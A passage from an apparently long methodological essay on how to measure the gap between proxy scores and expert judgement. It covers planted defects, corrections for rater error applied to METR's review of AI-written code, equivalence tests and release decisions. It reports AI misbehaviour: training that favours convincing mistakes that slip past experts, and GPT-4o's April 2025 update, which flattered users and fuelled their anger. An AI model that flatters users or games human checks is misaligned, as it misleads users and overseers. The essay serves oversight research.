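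Other evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. Clinicians who were present at a consultation can compare the note with what they remember, whereas a physician checking a chatbot's answer often has no similar memory to check it against. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reader has to recognize that something is missing.

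These studies show that experts can miss the same errors, but none of them trained a model against human approval and then tested expert raters on its outputs. Whether such training makes experts worse at finding errors in current models' outputs is still unknown.

### When shared errors reverse a comparison

If raters' errors favour the worse of two checkpoints, it can look better, and Dorner and Hardt give the exact condition. Let *s*₁ be the share of questions that only the better checkpoint answers correctly, and *s*₂ the share that only the worse one does. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the raters' accuracy on these two groups. The better checkpoint comes out ahead on average only if

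(2*q*₁ − 1)*s*₁ > (2*q*₂ − 1)*s*₂

Suppose only the old checkpoint is right on 12% of questions and only the new one is right on 8%, so the old one is 4 points better. Physicians see both answers and say which is correct. When only the new checkpoint is right, they pick its answer 90% of the time. The old checkpoint then comes out ahead only if they pick its answer on more than about 77% of the questions that it alone gets right. If the new checkpoint's mistakes are convincing enough to lower that figure to 75%, the new checkpoint appears 0.4 points better.

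Majority votes could correct this result, but not if most physicians miss the new checkpoint's mistakes. If 70% miss them, the new checkpoint appears 11 points better with one vote per question, 14 points better with a majority of three and 20 points better with an unlimited number of votes.

The bias can be worse when physicians pass or fail each answer separately, because the checkpoint with the more convincing mistakes then also gains on questions that both checkpoints get wrong.

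### Planted defects

To measure how often its physicians miss errors, a company can insert errors into some answers and mix them with ordinary ones. It might multiply a dose by ten, change a drug's name or delete the advice to seek urgent care. It should include omissions, grade each error by the harm it could cause, and record how often physicians object to sound answers.

Dong and colleagues found that raters notice large scoring errors more often than small ones. They changed some of an AI judge's scores for the videos, on a scale from 1 to 5, and showed their raters the changed and unchanged scores. The raters noticed 29% of the two-point changes, 41% of the three-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. They also rejected 10% of the accurate scores. An average catch rate would therefore depend heavily on the mix of large and small errors.

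These rates may still be too optimistic for harder errors. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that raters could detect only with knowledge from outside the video. The mistake about DNA, which fooled everyone, was that kind of error.

Rating different defects is more informative than rating the same ones repeatedly. If physicians rate 100 different defects once each, a catch rate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either way. If ten physicians each rate the same ten defects and ρ is 0.3, the 100 ratings are as informative as about 27 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 17 points either way. Estimating ρ takes at least two ratings per defect, so a sensible compromise is 50 defects with two ratings each.

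Planted defects can't fully represent the mistakes that training favours. An editor's errors may clash with the rest of the answer, while a trained chatbot may surround its errors with supporting arguments. The company should also collect real wrong answers from both checkpoints, using cases with a confirmed diagnosis or an official dose. With 100 wrong answers per checkpoint and one rating each, it could detect a rise of about 19 points in the share that physicians approve, from 30% to 49%. Wen and colleagues found increases of 18 to 24 points.

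### More time, different raters and later outcomes

Some shared errors come from working conditions. To measure their effect, the company can choose 100 rated answers at random and have physicians judge them again with an hour per answer, the patient's full record and a drug database. If 12 verdicts change from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, the original pass rate was about 10 percentage points too high, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 17 points.

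Giving raters more time does not supply knowledge they lack, and better tools introduce their own errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports how often AI reviewers raised false alarms on clean copies of scientific papers. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of flags were clearly false for all systems except two with openly available weights. In machine learning, the rate was below 10% for six of the nine systems and between 11.5% and 22.7% for the other three. An expert can dismiss a false alarm, but a low false-alarm rate does not show how many errors a tool misses.

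Raters with different training may miss different problems. A pharmacist might notice a drug interaction that physicians miss, and a nurse might notice that a patient could not follow the instructions. Suppose a panel has five physicians and five pharmacists, with an error correlation of 0.3 within each profession and 0.1 between them. The average correlation is then 0.19, and the ten raters are equivalent to 3.7 independent raters, compared with 2.7 if all ten came from one profession. If the two professions reach different average verdicts, at least one is biased or they apply different standards, but the difference alone does not show which. If their average verdicts agree, both professions may still have learned the same mistake.

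Later outcomes provide evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing an answer sounded. For a medical chatbot, these might be avoidable hospital admissions or a diagnosis confirmed by tests. These outcomes take time to appear and depend partly on whether patients followed the advice. Serious harm is also rare. If one conversation in 1,000 led to an avoidable admission before training and two in 1,000 did afterwards, the company would need about 23,500 conversations with each version to detect the difference reliably.

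User satisfaction is quicker to measure, but it has the weakness that the check is supposed to avoid. Chandna and colleagues criticize the experiment, but they also note that optimizing for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

### A common AI assistant

Companies increasingly give their raters an AI assistant that suggests a verdict or points out possible errors. If every rater uses the same assistant, they may all make the same mistakes.

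Suppose five physicians working alone each misjudge a random 10% of answers. They then use an assistant that gives the wrong verdict on 8% of answers, and each physician accepts its mistakes 60% of the time. On all other answers, the assistant's help lowers each physician's error rate to 3%.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Each physician's error rate | 10% | 7.6% |
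| Pairwise agreement | 82% | 91% |
| Correlation of errors | 0 | 0.34 |
| Error rate of a majority of five | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Every physician becomes more accurate, and agreement improves, but the panel's majority verdict is wrong six times as often. A company that looked only at agreement would think its gold labels had improved.

Human raters move towards an assistant's suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers to label quotations from community discussions, five per quotation. Only 8% of the labels GPT-4 proposed were chosen by all five workers when they saw no suggestions, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance.

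The suggestions also raised GPT-4's own score. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the crowd's majority vote, using a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 when people had worked alone and 0.79 when they had seen its suggestions. If the model making the suggestions is also the proxy, or resembles it, this effect shrinks the measured gap. The labels were subjective and the raters were not experts, so physicians checking a dose may be less influenced by suggestions.

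In the study by Dong and colleagues, agreement between raters rose from an alpha of 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw an AI judge's scores and reasons. The raters' average error also fell, from 0.87 to 0.73 points, so the closer agreement may partly reflect better judgement. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments. Measured against references based only on the raters' original scores, the error fell by 0.05 to 0.10 points instead of 0.14. No group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the change could also have come from practice.

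Assistants seem most useful for finding what people overlook. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators' labels were mostly right, but for many categories the annotators missed about half of the relevant examples. A language model found some of the missed examples. Annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators took about 50% longer to label texts when they did not see the model's labels first, and their agreement fell only slightly. The small drop is weak evidence that the model's labels had little influence, because the first phase had only these two annotators and 40 texts.

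The form of the assistance also matters. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation, with 25 participants for each. Participants trusted wrong answers most often when they saw only arguments for the answer, and least often when they saw arguments both for and against it.

A company that wants to use an assistant can collect each physician's verdict before and after showing the assistant's analysis, and estimate the gap from each set of verdicts. It should also randomly assign some physicians to reconsider their verdicts without the assistant, and include planted defects that the assistant misses. If the assisted physicians agree with each other more than the unassisted ones do but catch fewer of those defects, the assistant is making their errors more alike.

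## Correcting a measured gap for rater error

Planted defects show how often raters accept bad work. A company can also mix in work it already knows is good and count how often raters reject it. If it knows both error rates, it can correct the measured gap, although the correction adds uncertainty.

### Maintainers' reviews of AI-written code

In March 2026 METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human review. The tests came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. An AI model writes a code change to resolve each issue, and the change passes if the updated software succeeds on a set of tests. The proxy is the test result, and the gold label is whether the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, would accept the change.

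Four maintainers of three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 issues. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests. The main analysis left out the other 31 and assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes for the same issues, all of which the projects had previously accepted. They knew that some of the changes they were reviewing came from people, but not which ones. They accepted only 68% of the 47. If maintainers reject about a third of good human work, they probably reject some good AI work too, so METR divided their acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68.

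| | Before correction | After dividing by 68% |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes that pass the tests | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| AI changes that maintainers accept | 22.7% | 33.4% |
| Proxy–gold gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |
| Standard error reported | 2.2 points | 2.7 points |

The percentages in the first two rows follow from the two gaps. The tests' pass rate needs no correction because all the human changes pass the tests.

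### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Dividing by 68% is a special case of a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose that a share *p* of changes is really acceptable. Reviewers wrongly reject a fraction *u* of the acceptable changes and wrongly accept a fraction *v* of the rest. The share they accept is then

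*r* = (1 − *u*)*p* + *v*(1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*r* − *v*) / (1 − *u* − *v*)

If reviewers never accept a bad change, *v* is zero and the formula becomes *r*/(1 − *u*). The known-good items put *u* at 32%, so the corrected acceptance rate is 22.7%/0.68, or 33.4%. If 334 of 1,000 AI changes were acceptable and maintainers recognized 68% of them, they would accept 227.

The division therefore assumes that maintainers never accepted a bad change and that they rejected good AI changes as often as good human ones. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) stress that error rates measured on one set of items must also hold for the items in the main study. They also note that the formula fails when *u* + *v* = 1, because reviewers then accept good and bad work equally often, so their verdicts contain no information about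 *p*.

### The uncertainty of the 68%

The reported standard error of 2.7 points leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. That figure comes from 47 changes, so its standard error is √(0.68 × 0.32/47), or 6.8 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%. Dividing by 54% instead of 68% would shrink the gap to about 15 points, and dividing by 80% would widen it to 29.

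Rogan and Gladen's variance formula includes this uncertainty. If reviewers judge *n* ordinary items, *m* known-good items and *k* known-bad items, the variance of the corrected rate is

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*²*u*(1 − *u*)/*m* + (1 − *p*)²*v*(1 − *v*)/*k*] / (1 − *u* − *v*)²

With no false acceptances, the term for known-good items contributes a standard error of *p* times the relative error of the 68%. That relative error is 6.8/68, or 10%, so the contribution is about 3.3 points. Combined with the reported 2.7 points, it gives

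√(2.7² + 3.3²) = 4.3 points

Correcting for rater error widens the gap's 95% confidence interval from 19–30 points to about 16–33, which is still far from zero. The gap would disappear only if maintainers accepted as few as 39% of good changes, well below the rates consistent with the 47 reviews.

Even a standard error of 4.3 points is probably too low, because the calculation treats all changes as independent. Up to five of them address the same issue, and a single maintainer may have reviewed them all. But the standard error would have to nearly triple, to more than 12 points, before the gap stopped being significant.

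The 47 human changes now account for about 60% of the variance. To save time, METR had maintainers review only half of the human changes. Reviewing all 95 would have lowered the standard error to about 3.6 points. With the same total number of reviews, replacing 48 of the AI changes with the remaining human ones would have lowered it to roughly 3.8.

#### When the correction overturns a result

Correcting for error in this way can leave a smaller effect indistinguishable from zero. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, reanalysed a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, in which 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive. The original researchers adjusted for the make-up of their sample and estimated an infection rate between 2.5% and 4.2%. But the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people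 known to be uninfected, a result compatible with a false-positive rate high enough to explain nearly all 50 positives. When Gelman and Carpenter included this uncertainty, without adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) describes a case closer to an AI spot check. An automatic scorer put two experimental conditions 11.3 percentage points apart, and correcting for its errors reduced the difference to 3.2 points. The researchers measured those errors on 48 items per condition, about as many as the 47 human code changes. The interval around the corrected difference included zero, so they concluded that the correction could not support a headline result. A sample of about 50 items can be enough to measure a gap of 24 points, but it is too small for a gap of 3 points.

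#### Planning the known items

The best mix of known-good and known-bad items depends on what share of the work being rated is good. Suppose that 90% of a chatbot's answers are acceptable, and that physicians wrongly reject 10% of good answers and wrongly accept 30% of bad ones. With 50 known items of each kind, uncertainty about the error rates adds a standard error of 6.5 percentage points to the corrected pass rate. With 85 known-good and 15 known-bad items, it adds 5.3 points. Because most of the chatbot's answers are good, a mistake in the estimated false-rejection rate changes the corrected pass rate more than an equal mistake in the false-acceptance rate.

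A company rarely knows the error rates in advance. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, suggest starting with about ten items of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the remaining items between the kinds. They apply the correction to AI judges, treating human labels as the truth, but the arithmetic is the same for human raters.

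The variance formula is good enough for planning, but the simple confidence interval based on it is known to perform poorly (*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*). Resampling is a practical alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI model to find pairs of reviewers' comments that made similar points, and corrected the count for the model's errors. Each of 10,000 rounds drew a new sample of 82 papers and new error rates consistent with the model's results on 164 known pairs, then recalculated the corrected figure. The middle 95% of the results formed the confidence interval. For code reviews, each round should draw whole issues, so that all the changes for an issue stay together.

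### False acceptances

The METR study had no known-bad items, so it could not measure how often maintainers accept a change they should reject, which does happen. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed changes that popular open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the AI agents' changes and 2.34% of the human ones needed a fix for a problem that the change had introduced.

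Accounting for false acceptances makes the corrected gap larger, because some of the AI changes that maintainers accepted should not count. If 3.68% of those acceptances were mistakes, the corrected gap would rise from 24.2 to 25.4 points. The true share could be higher, since many faults take more than a month to surface. Maintainers accepted 39% of the AI changes that passed the tests. If they wrongly accepted 10% of the bad ones, the gap would be about 28 points, and at 20% it would be about 34, almost the same as before any correction. Assuming no false acceptances therefore gives a conservative estimate of the gap.

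The tests may also fail good changes, which would make the gap smaller. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue. Applying that rate of 3.7% to all failed changes would reduce the corrected gap to about 22 points. With so few issues, the rate could be as high as 19%, which would leave a gap of about 12 points. The 31 changes were not a random sample, and the one acceptance could have been a maintainer's mistake.

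### Equal error on human and AI work

Dividing by 68% corrects too little if maintainers judge AI-written code more harshly than human-written code, because they then reject more than 32% of the good AI changes. The maintainers did not know where each change came from, but they could sometimes have guessed, because AI code has recognizable patterns and the human changes were already part of the projects' history.

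Some reviewers say they treat AI code differently. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed automated tests, without further explanation.

| Type of change | Willing if a human wrote it | Willing if AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
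| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |

If maintainers' acceptance of good changes fell in the same proportion as for cleanup, from 68% to 58%, the corrected gap would be about 18 points. The drop for restructuring would more than eliminate the gap. But these drops are based on stated intentions about openly labelled work. Rahman and colleagues call the differences upper bounds on the effect of authorship, partly because the question about AI always came second and mentioned additional human explanation.

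Experimental evidence suggests otherwise. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. Seniority biased the ratings, but disclosed AI use did not. Because the code stayed the same, the experiment isolates the label's effect better than a survey can. Maintainers who saw no label therefore seem unlikely to have had a strong prejudice.

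Maintainers can make errors at different rates on human and AI changes without being prejudiced. The human changes had already been reviewed and revised, while the AI models had one attempt. If acceptable AI changes tend to be closer to the borderline, maintainers will wrongly reject more of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured how much such differences can matter when an AI judge grades two models' answers. It used the shrinkage factor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0 for a judge that cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. On biology questions, one judge's factor was 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Applying the same correction to both models on these questions produced a confident estimate that the more accurate model was the less accurate one.

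If the maintainers make few false acceptances, they are much better judges than that, so any mismatch has less effect. Still, testing the assumption directly would require AI-written changes known to be good, such as ones that a project accepted and has not had to fix since. Likewise, a company that checks a chatbot should include good answers from both the chatbot and physicians among its known items.

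### Errors, changed norms or taste

The correction also assumes that rejecting a known-good change is a mistake. The 32% rejection rate could instead reflect changes in the projects' standards or differences in maintainers' tastes, and each explanation implies a different gap.

- If the rejections were errors, such as misreading a change, the corrected gap of 24.2 points is right. Errors are plausible because maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks.
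- If the projects have become stricter, the human changes are no longer known to be good. The maintainers correctly applied today's standard to both kinds of work, and the gap by that standard is the raw 34.9 points.
- If the rejections reflect taste, another maintainer might have accepted the same changes. As with any question of opinion, each refusal then counts towards the gold label, so the raw gap is again the right estimate.

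If half of the rejections were errors and half followed stricter standards, the gap would fall in between, at about 30 points.

Maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. The human changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%. Maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 human changes but rated only about 7 below 80%, so at least 8 of the rejected changes were close to acceptable. METR interprets this as a sign that the last stage of acceptance is subjective. That is reasonable, but a change rated 90% could equally have fallen short because of a new style rule or a small fault that the maintainer imagined. The roughly 7 ratings below 80% are harder to attribute to taste.

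If a change counts as good when it passes the tests and is rated at least 80% for progress, the raw gap is 23.8 points (standard error 2.0). Only 85% of human changes clear this bar, and correcting for that reduces the gap to about 18 points. Disagreement over finishing touches therefore explains some, but far from all, of the gap between test results and maintainers' judgements.

Comparing acceptance rates for human and AI changes does not require deciding why maintainers rejected some of the human ones. Among changes that passed the tests, maintainers accepted 68% of the human ones and 39% of the AI ones, a difference of 29 percentage points with a standard error of about 7. This difference measures how much less acceptable the AI changes were than finished human work, but it does not estimate the proxy's error.

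To separate the explanations, researchers could check whether maintainers rejected older human changes more often, which would suggest that standards had changed. They could also apply the tests for contested items, such as repeat reviews. The two scikit-learn maintainers reviewed different changes, so the study does not measure how often two maintainers of one project agree.

### Variation between projects and over time

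The size of the gap depends on the project, and its growth over time also depends on which models the analysis includes. These figures are all corrected, and the standard errors in brackets do not include the baseline's uncertainty.

| Changes included | Gap | Yearly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.2 points (2.7) | +9.6 points (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best available at release | 20.6 points (3.0) | +4.1 points (12.1) |
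| scikit-learn | 18.3 points (4.6) | −12.1 points (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 points (4.1) | +21.4 points (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 points (5.2) | +23.7 points (10.5) |

All three projects have a gap, but pytest's is more than twice scikit-learn's. Sphinx and pytest each had only one maintainer in the study, so a strict reviewer could account for some of the difference. Three projects are also too few to estimate the average gap across open-source software. Treating them as a random sample gives an average of 28 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 61.

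The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker than the evidence that it exists. With a standard error of 5.5 points, the study could reliably detect only a yearly change of about 15 points or more, or 16 once uncertainty in the 68% is included. If the gap really grew by 9.6 points a year, a study like this would find a significant change only about 41% of the time. The standard error also leaves out any uncertainty from the choice of the five models. Excluding GPT-5, the only one that was not the best available at its release, cuts the estimated yearly growth by more than half.

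The gap could grow even if the tests had not become a worse guide. The reported trends imply that the share of AI changes passing the tests rose by about 28 points a year. If the share of passing changes that were acceptable had stayed the same, the corrected gap would have grown by about 12 points a year simply because more changes passed. The measured growth of 9.6 points is slightly less than that, so it gives no evidence that newer models pass the tests at the expense of what maintainers want.

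The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which later models have long since surpassed, and the benchmark is also less trusted now. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) cites flawed tests and the leaking of benchmark material into training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a newer benchmark that grades changes with hidden tests and a rubric written by maintainers, covering style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Its scores should be closer to maintainers' decisions, but a rubric is still a proxy, and measuring the remaining gap would again require maintainers' reviews and known-good changes.

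## Reporting a gap and deciding what to do

METR's gap of 24 points was large enough to remain significant after correction. Many spot checks are less conclusive, with an estimated gap of a few points and an interval that includes zero.

Suppose ten physicians pass or fail 400 of a chatbot's answers, with one physician per answer. The proxy passes 81% of the answers and the physicians pass 77%, so the estimated gap is 4 percentage points. Based on the HealthBench figures, the standard error of the gap is 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 9.7. This result is not statistically significant, but it does not rule out a gap. A true gap of 8 points would fit the result as well as a true gap of zero, because both are 4 points from the estimate. If the true gap were 5 points, a check like this would miss it about 60% of the time.

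Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched a psychology journal for the words "no effect" and found them in 108 articles. In almost all of these, the only basis for the conclusion was a non-significant result.

### Testing against a tolerable gap

A company can test whether a gap is small enough to accept, although no sample can prove that it is exactly zero. The company sets a tolerable gap, say 5 points, before collecting any ratings. After collecting them, it adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimated gap. If the total is below 5 points, it concludes that the true gap is tolerable. When the true gap is 5 points or more, this rule wrongly accepts the gap at most 5% of the time.

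Combining this test with the usual test against zero gives four possible results.

| Estimated gap | Standard error | Significantly above zero? | Upper limit | Conclusion if 5 points is tolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2.0 | No | 4.3 points | Any gap is tolerable |
| 3 points | 1.0 | Yes | 4.6 points | There is a gap, but it is tolerable |
| 6 points | 2.0 | Yes | 9.3 points | There is a gap, and it may be too large |
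| 4 points | 2.9 | No | 8.8 points | The check is inconclusive |

The first and last rows would both appear as "no significant gap" in a careless report.

To have an 80% chance of passing the test when the true gap is zero, the company needs a tolerable gap of at least about 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84). Its standard error is 2.9 points, so it can usually support only the claim that the gap is under about 7 points. Supporting a tolerable gap of 5 points would take about 580 cases with 40 physicians. With ten physicians, no number of cases would be enough, because their differences in leniency keep the smallest tolerable gap they can support above 5.2 points.

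These figures assume that the proxy is perfect on average. If the true gap is 2 points, the check has to distinguish 2 from 5 instead of 0 from 5, and the 40 physicians would need about 4,500 cases.

If a proxy that is too strict would also cause problems, the company has to show that the gap is both below +5 and above −5. Statisticians call this procedure two one-sided tests, or TOST. It raises the multiplier from 2.49 to 2.93, so a standard error of 2.9 points supports a limit of about 8.5 points in either direction.

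#### Choosing the tolerable gap

The tolerable gap should depend on what the company would do about a larger one. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) suggests asking what the smallest result is that would change clinical practice. A company can similarly ask what the smallest gap is that would make it stop training or delay a release. If training raised the proxy score by 8 points and the gap grew by less than 4, more than half of the improvement is real, which may be enough to justify the release.

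Authorities disagree about what to do when nobody can say how large a gap must be to matter. Lakens proposes that psychologists use the smallest effect their study has enough power to detect. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects an arbitrary limit chosen because a trial can achieve it. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important difference, the agency wants researchers to say so.

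The agency's rule is better suited to a release decision. Under Lakens's proposal, a company that hired fewer physicians would be allowed a larger gap. His proposal makes more sense in exploratory research, where no decision depends on the limit.

Statistical arguments for a limit are also weaker than they look. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) treats differences of less than 3 points on a 100-point scale as negligible, partly because 3 points is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation. But an average loss of 3 points could mean that every translation is slightly worse or that one in 30 is 90 points worse. The paper also gives results for limits of 5 and 7 points, which readers who would accept larger differences can use.

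Another solution is to report the smallest limit on the gap that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. In the example with a 4-point estimate, that limit is 8.8 points. The company should always publish this figure, but it still needs to set a tolerable gap in advance. Otherwise it could set the tolerable gap at 9 points after seeing the result.

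### What to report

Published claims that two AI systems perform equally well rarely meet these standards. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed version of a model was as good as the original. None included a tolerable difference set in advance, and none came with published item-by-item results for the tasks in question.

Singh also compared two ways of compressing the same model on 1,000 mathematics problems. They gave different results on 17.7% of the problems, but most of these differences cancelled out, so their accuracy differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Singh calculates that 2,730 problems would give an 80% chance of showing the methods to be within 2 points of each other. But the calculation uses the one-sided multiplier for a two-sided claim, so the chance is actually about 60%, and reaching 80% would take about 3,800 problems.

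A report on a spot check should include:

- whose judgement the gold label represents, which outputs the sample came from and what question the raters answered
- how many raters took part, their qualifications and how they shared the work
- the number of items and the number of ratings per item
- agreement between raters before any discussion, with the name of the statistic
- the item, within-item and leniency variances, and whether they come from the pilot or the check
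- the adjudication rule, who applied it and how much it changed the estimate
- the estimated gap before and after any correction, with a confidence interval that allows for differences between raters
- the smallest detectable gap, and the tolerable gap with the reason for choosing it
- how many planted defects the raters caught.

Readers can use the variances to calculate what a larger panel could have detected. Individual ratings with coded rater identities are even more useful, because other researchers can analyse them in new ways. Homan and colleagues found very few public datasets that have many items and keep the individual ratings.

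The planted defects matter most when a check finds no gap. The European Medicines Agency warns that a trial too insensitive to detect differences makes treatments look more alike than they are. In an example from *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8 and 10% if 10% of participants end up taking the other group's treatment. Similarly, when physicians miss the same errors as the proxy, a spot check makes the gap look smaller than it is.

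Here is a misleading summary of the check described at the start of this section:

> Ten physicians reviewed 400 of the chatbot's answers. Their pass rate did not differ significantly from the reward model's (p = 0.17), which confirms that the reward model still reflects expert judgement.

Both the sample size and the *p*-value are correct, but the conclusion does not follow from them. A better summary of the same data is:

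> The reward model passed 81% of the chatbot's answers. Ten US family physicians, each judging 40 answers from a random sample of 400, passed 77%. The estimated gap for US family physicians in general is 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 9.7). The check could reliably detect only a gap of 8.2 points or more. The company had set a tolerable gap of 5 points because a larger one would cancel most of the gain from training. It does not know whether the true gap is below 5 points. In the pilot, pairs of physicians agreed on 78% of answers, and the variances were 0.065 between items, 0.108 within items and 0.0043 for leniency. Nobody adjudicated disputes or corrected the estimate for rater error. The physicians caught 35 of 50 planted defects, so they may also have passed some bad answers.

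### When the tolerable gap is too small to detect

If a company can tolerate a gap of only 5 points but can detect only gaps of 8.2 points or more, its most direct option is to recruit more physicians. Forty physicians judging about 820 cases could detect a 5-point gap. If the physicians disagree because the question is unclear, rewriting the question may cost less than recruiting.

The company can also narrow its question. If it wants to know only what its own ten physicians think, leniency no longer adds uncertainty, and 400 cases can support a limit of 5.2 points instead of 7.3. If it wants to know only whether the gap has grown, it can have the same panel judge both checkpoints, so any constant leniency cancels out.

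Training less between checks leaves less room for a gap to develop, though it does not make the checks more sensitive. In the best-of-*n* formula from Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the distance from the original model halves the benefit from optimization and cuts the harm from overoptimization to a quarter. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning experiments this had much the same effect as stopping early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance, although they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

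### False alarms and misses

If the company can't afford any of these options, it has to decide on weak evidence. Waiting for a significant result makes sense only if false alarms would do much more harm than misses.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 updates create a harmful gap of 6 points and the other 80 create no gap. Delaying a harmless update loses one week of work, and releasing a harmful one does as much harm as losing ten weeks. The company estimates the gap for each update with a standard error of 2.9 points and delays the update if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

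| Threshold for a delay | Harmless updates delayed | Harmful updates released | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 points (significant at the 5% level) | 2 | 9 | 94 weeks |
| 3 points | 12 | 3 | 42 weeks |
| 1.7 points | 22 | 1.4 | 36 weeks |

The usual significance threshold costs far more than the other two. If a delay cost as much as a harmful release, the best threshold would rise from 1.7 to 4.9 points. The company will have to guess some of these numbers, but if it insisted on significance, it would still be guessing about costs, without examining the guess.

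A Bayesian analysis can express the result as a probability, which suits such decisions. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends this kind of analysis as one way to study whether a meaningful effect is absent. If the company considered all gap sizes equally likely beforehand, an estimate of 4 points with a standard error of 2.9 would mean a 63% chance that the true gap is below 5 points.

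### The April 2025 ChatGPT update

OpenAI faced a decision like this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

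Before the release, the automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty. It chose to rely on the favourable metrics over the testers' subjective impressions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

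Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. If that report is right, OpenAI had stronger evidence than its own account suggests.

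The favourable metrics were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because they measured user approval, which the model had been trained to win. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's user tests measure those same ratings, along with preferences and usage. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on what users liked.

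Even vague unease among testers can justify delaying an update. Suppose 5% of updates are seriously faulty, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has about a 14% chance of being seriously faulty. If releasing a faulty update does ten times as much harm as delaying a sound one, a delay is worthwhile whenever that chance exceeds about 9%.

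One failure does not show how reliable testers' impressions are. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the preceding year, and it does not report how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well. A company can learn how reliable these impressions are by recording testers' opinions before they see any metrics. It can also test a vague worry by giving raters a specific question. If testers suspect flattery, raters could compare 200 pairs of answers from the old and new versions and say which answer in each pair is more flattering. Leaving aside differences between raters, this would reliably detect the difference if the new version were more flattering in 60% of pairs.

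OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception and personality, even when it has only qualitative evidence and the user tests look good.

### Small gaps that add up

OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes in the April update had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the sycophancy together. Small gaps can also accumulate over a series of updates.

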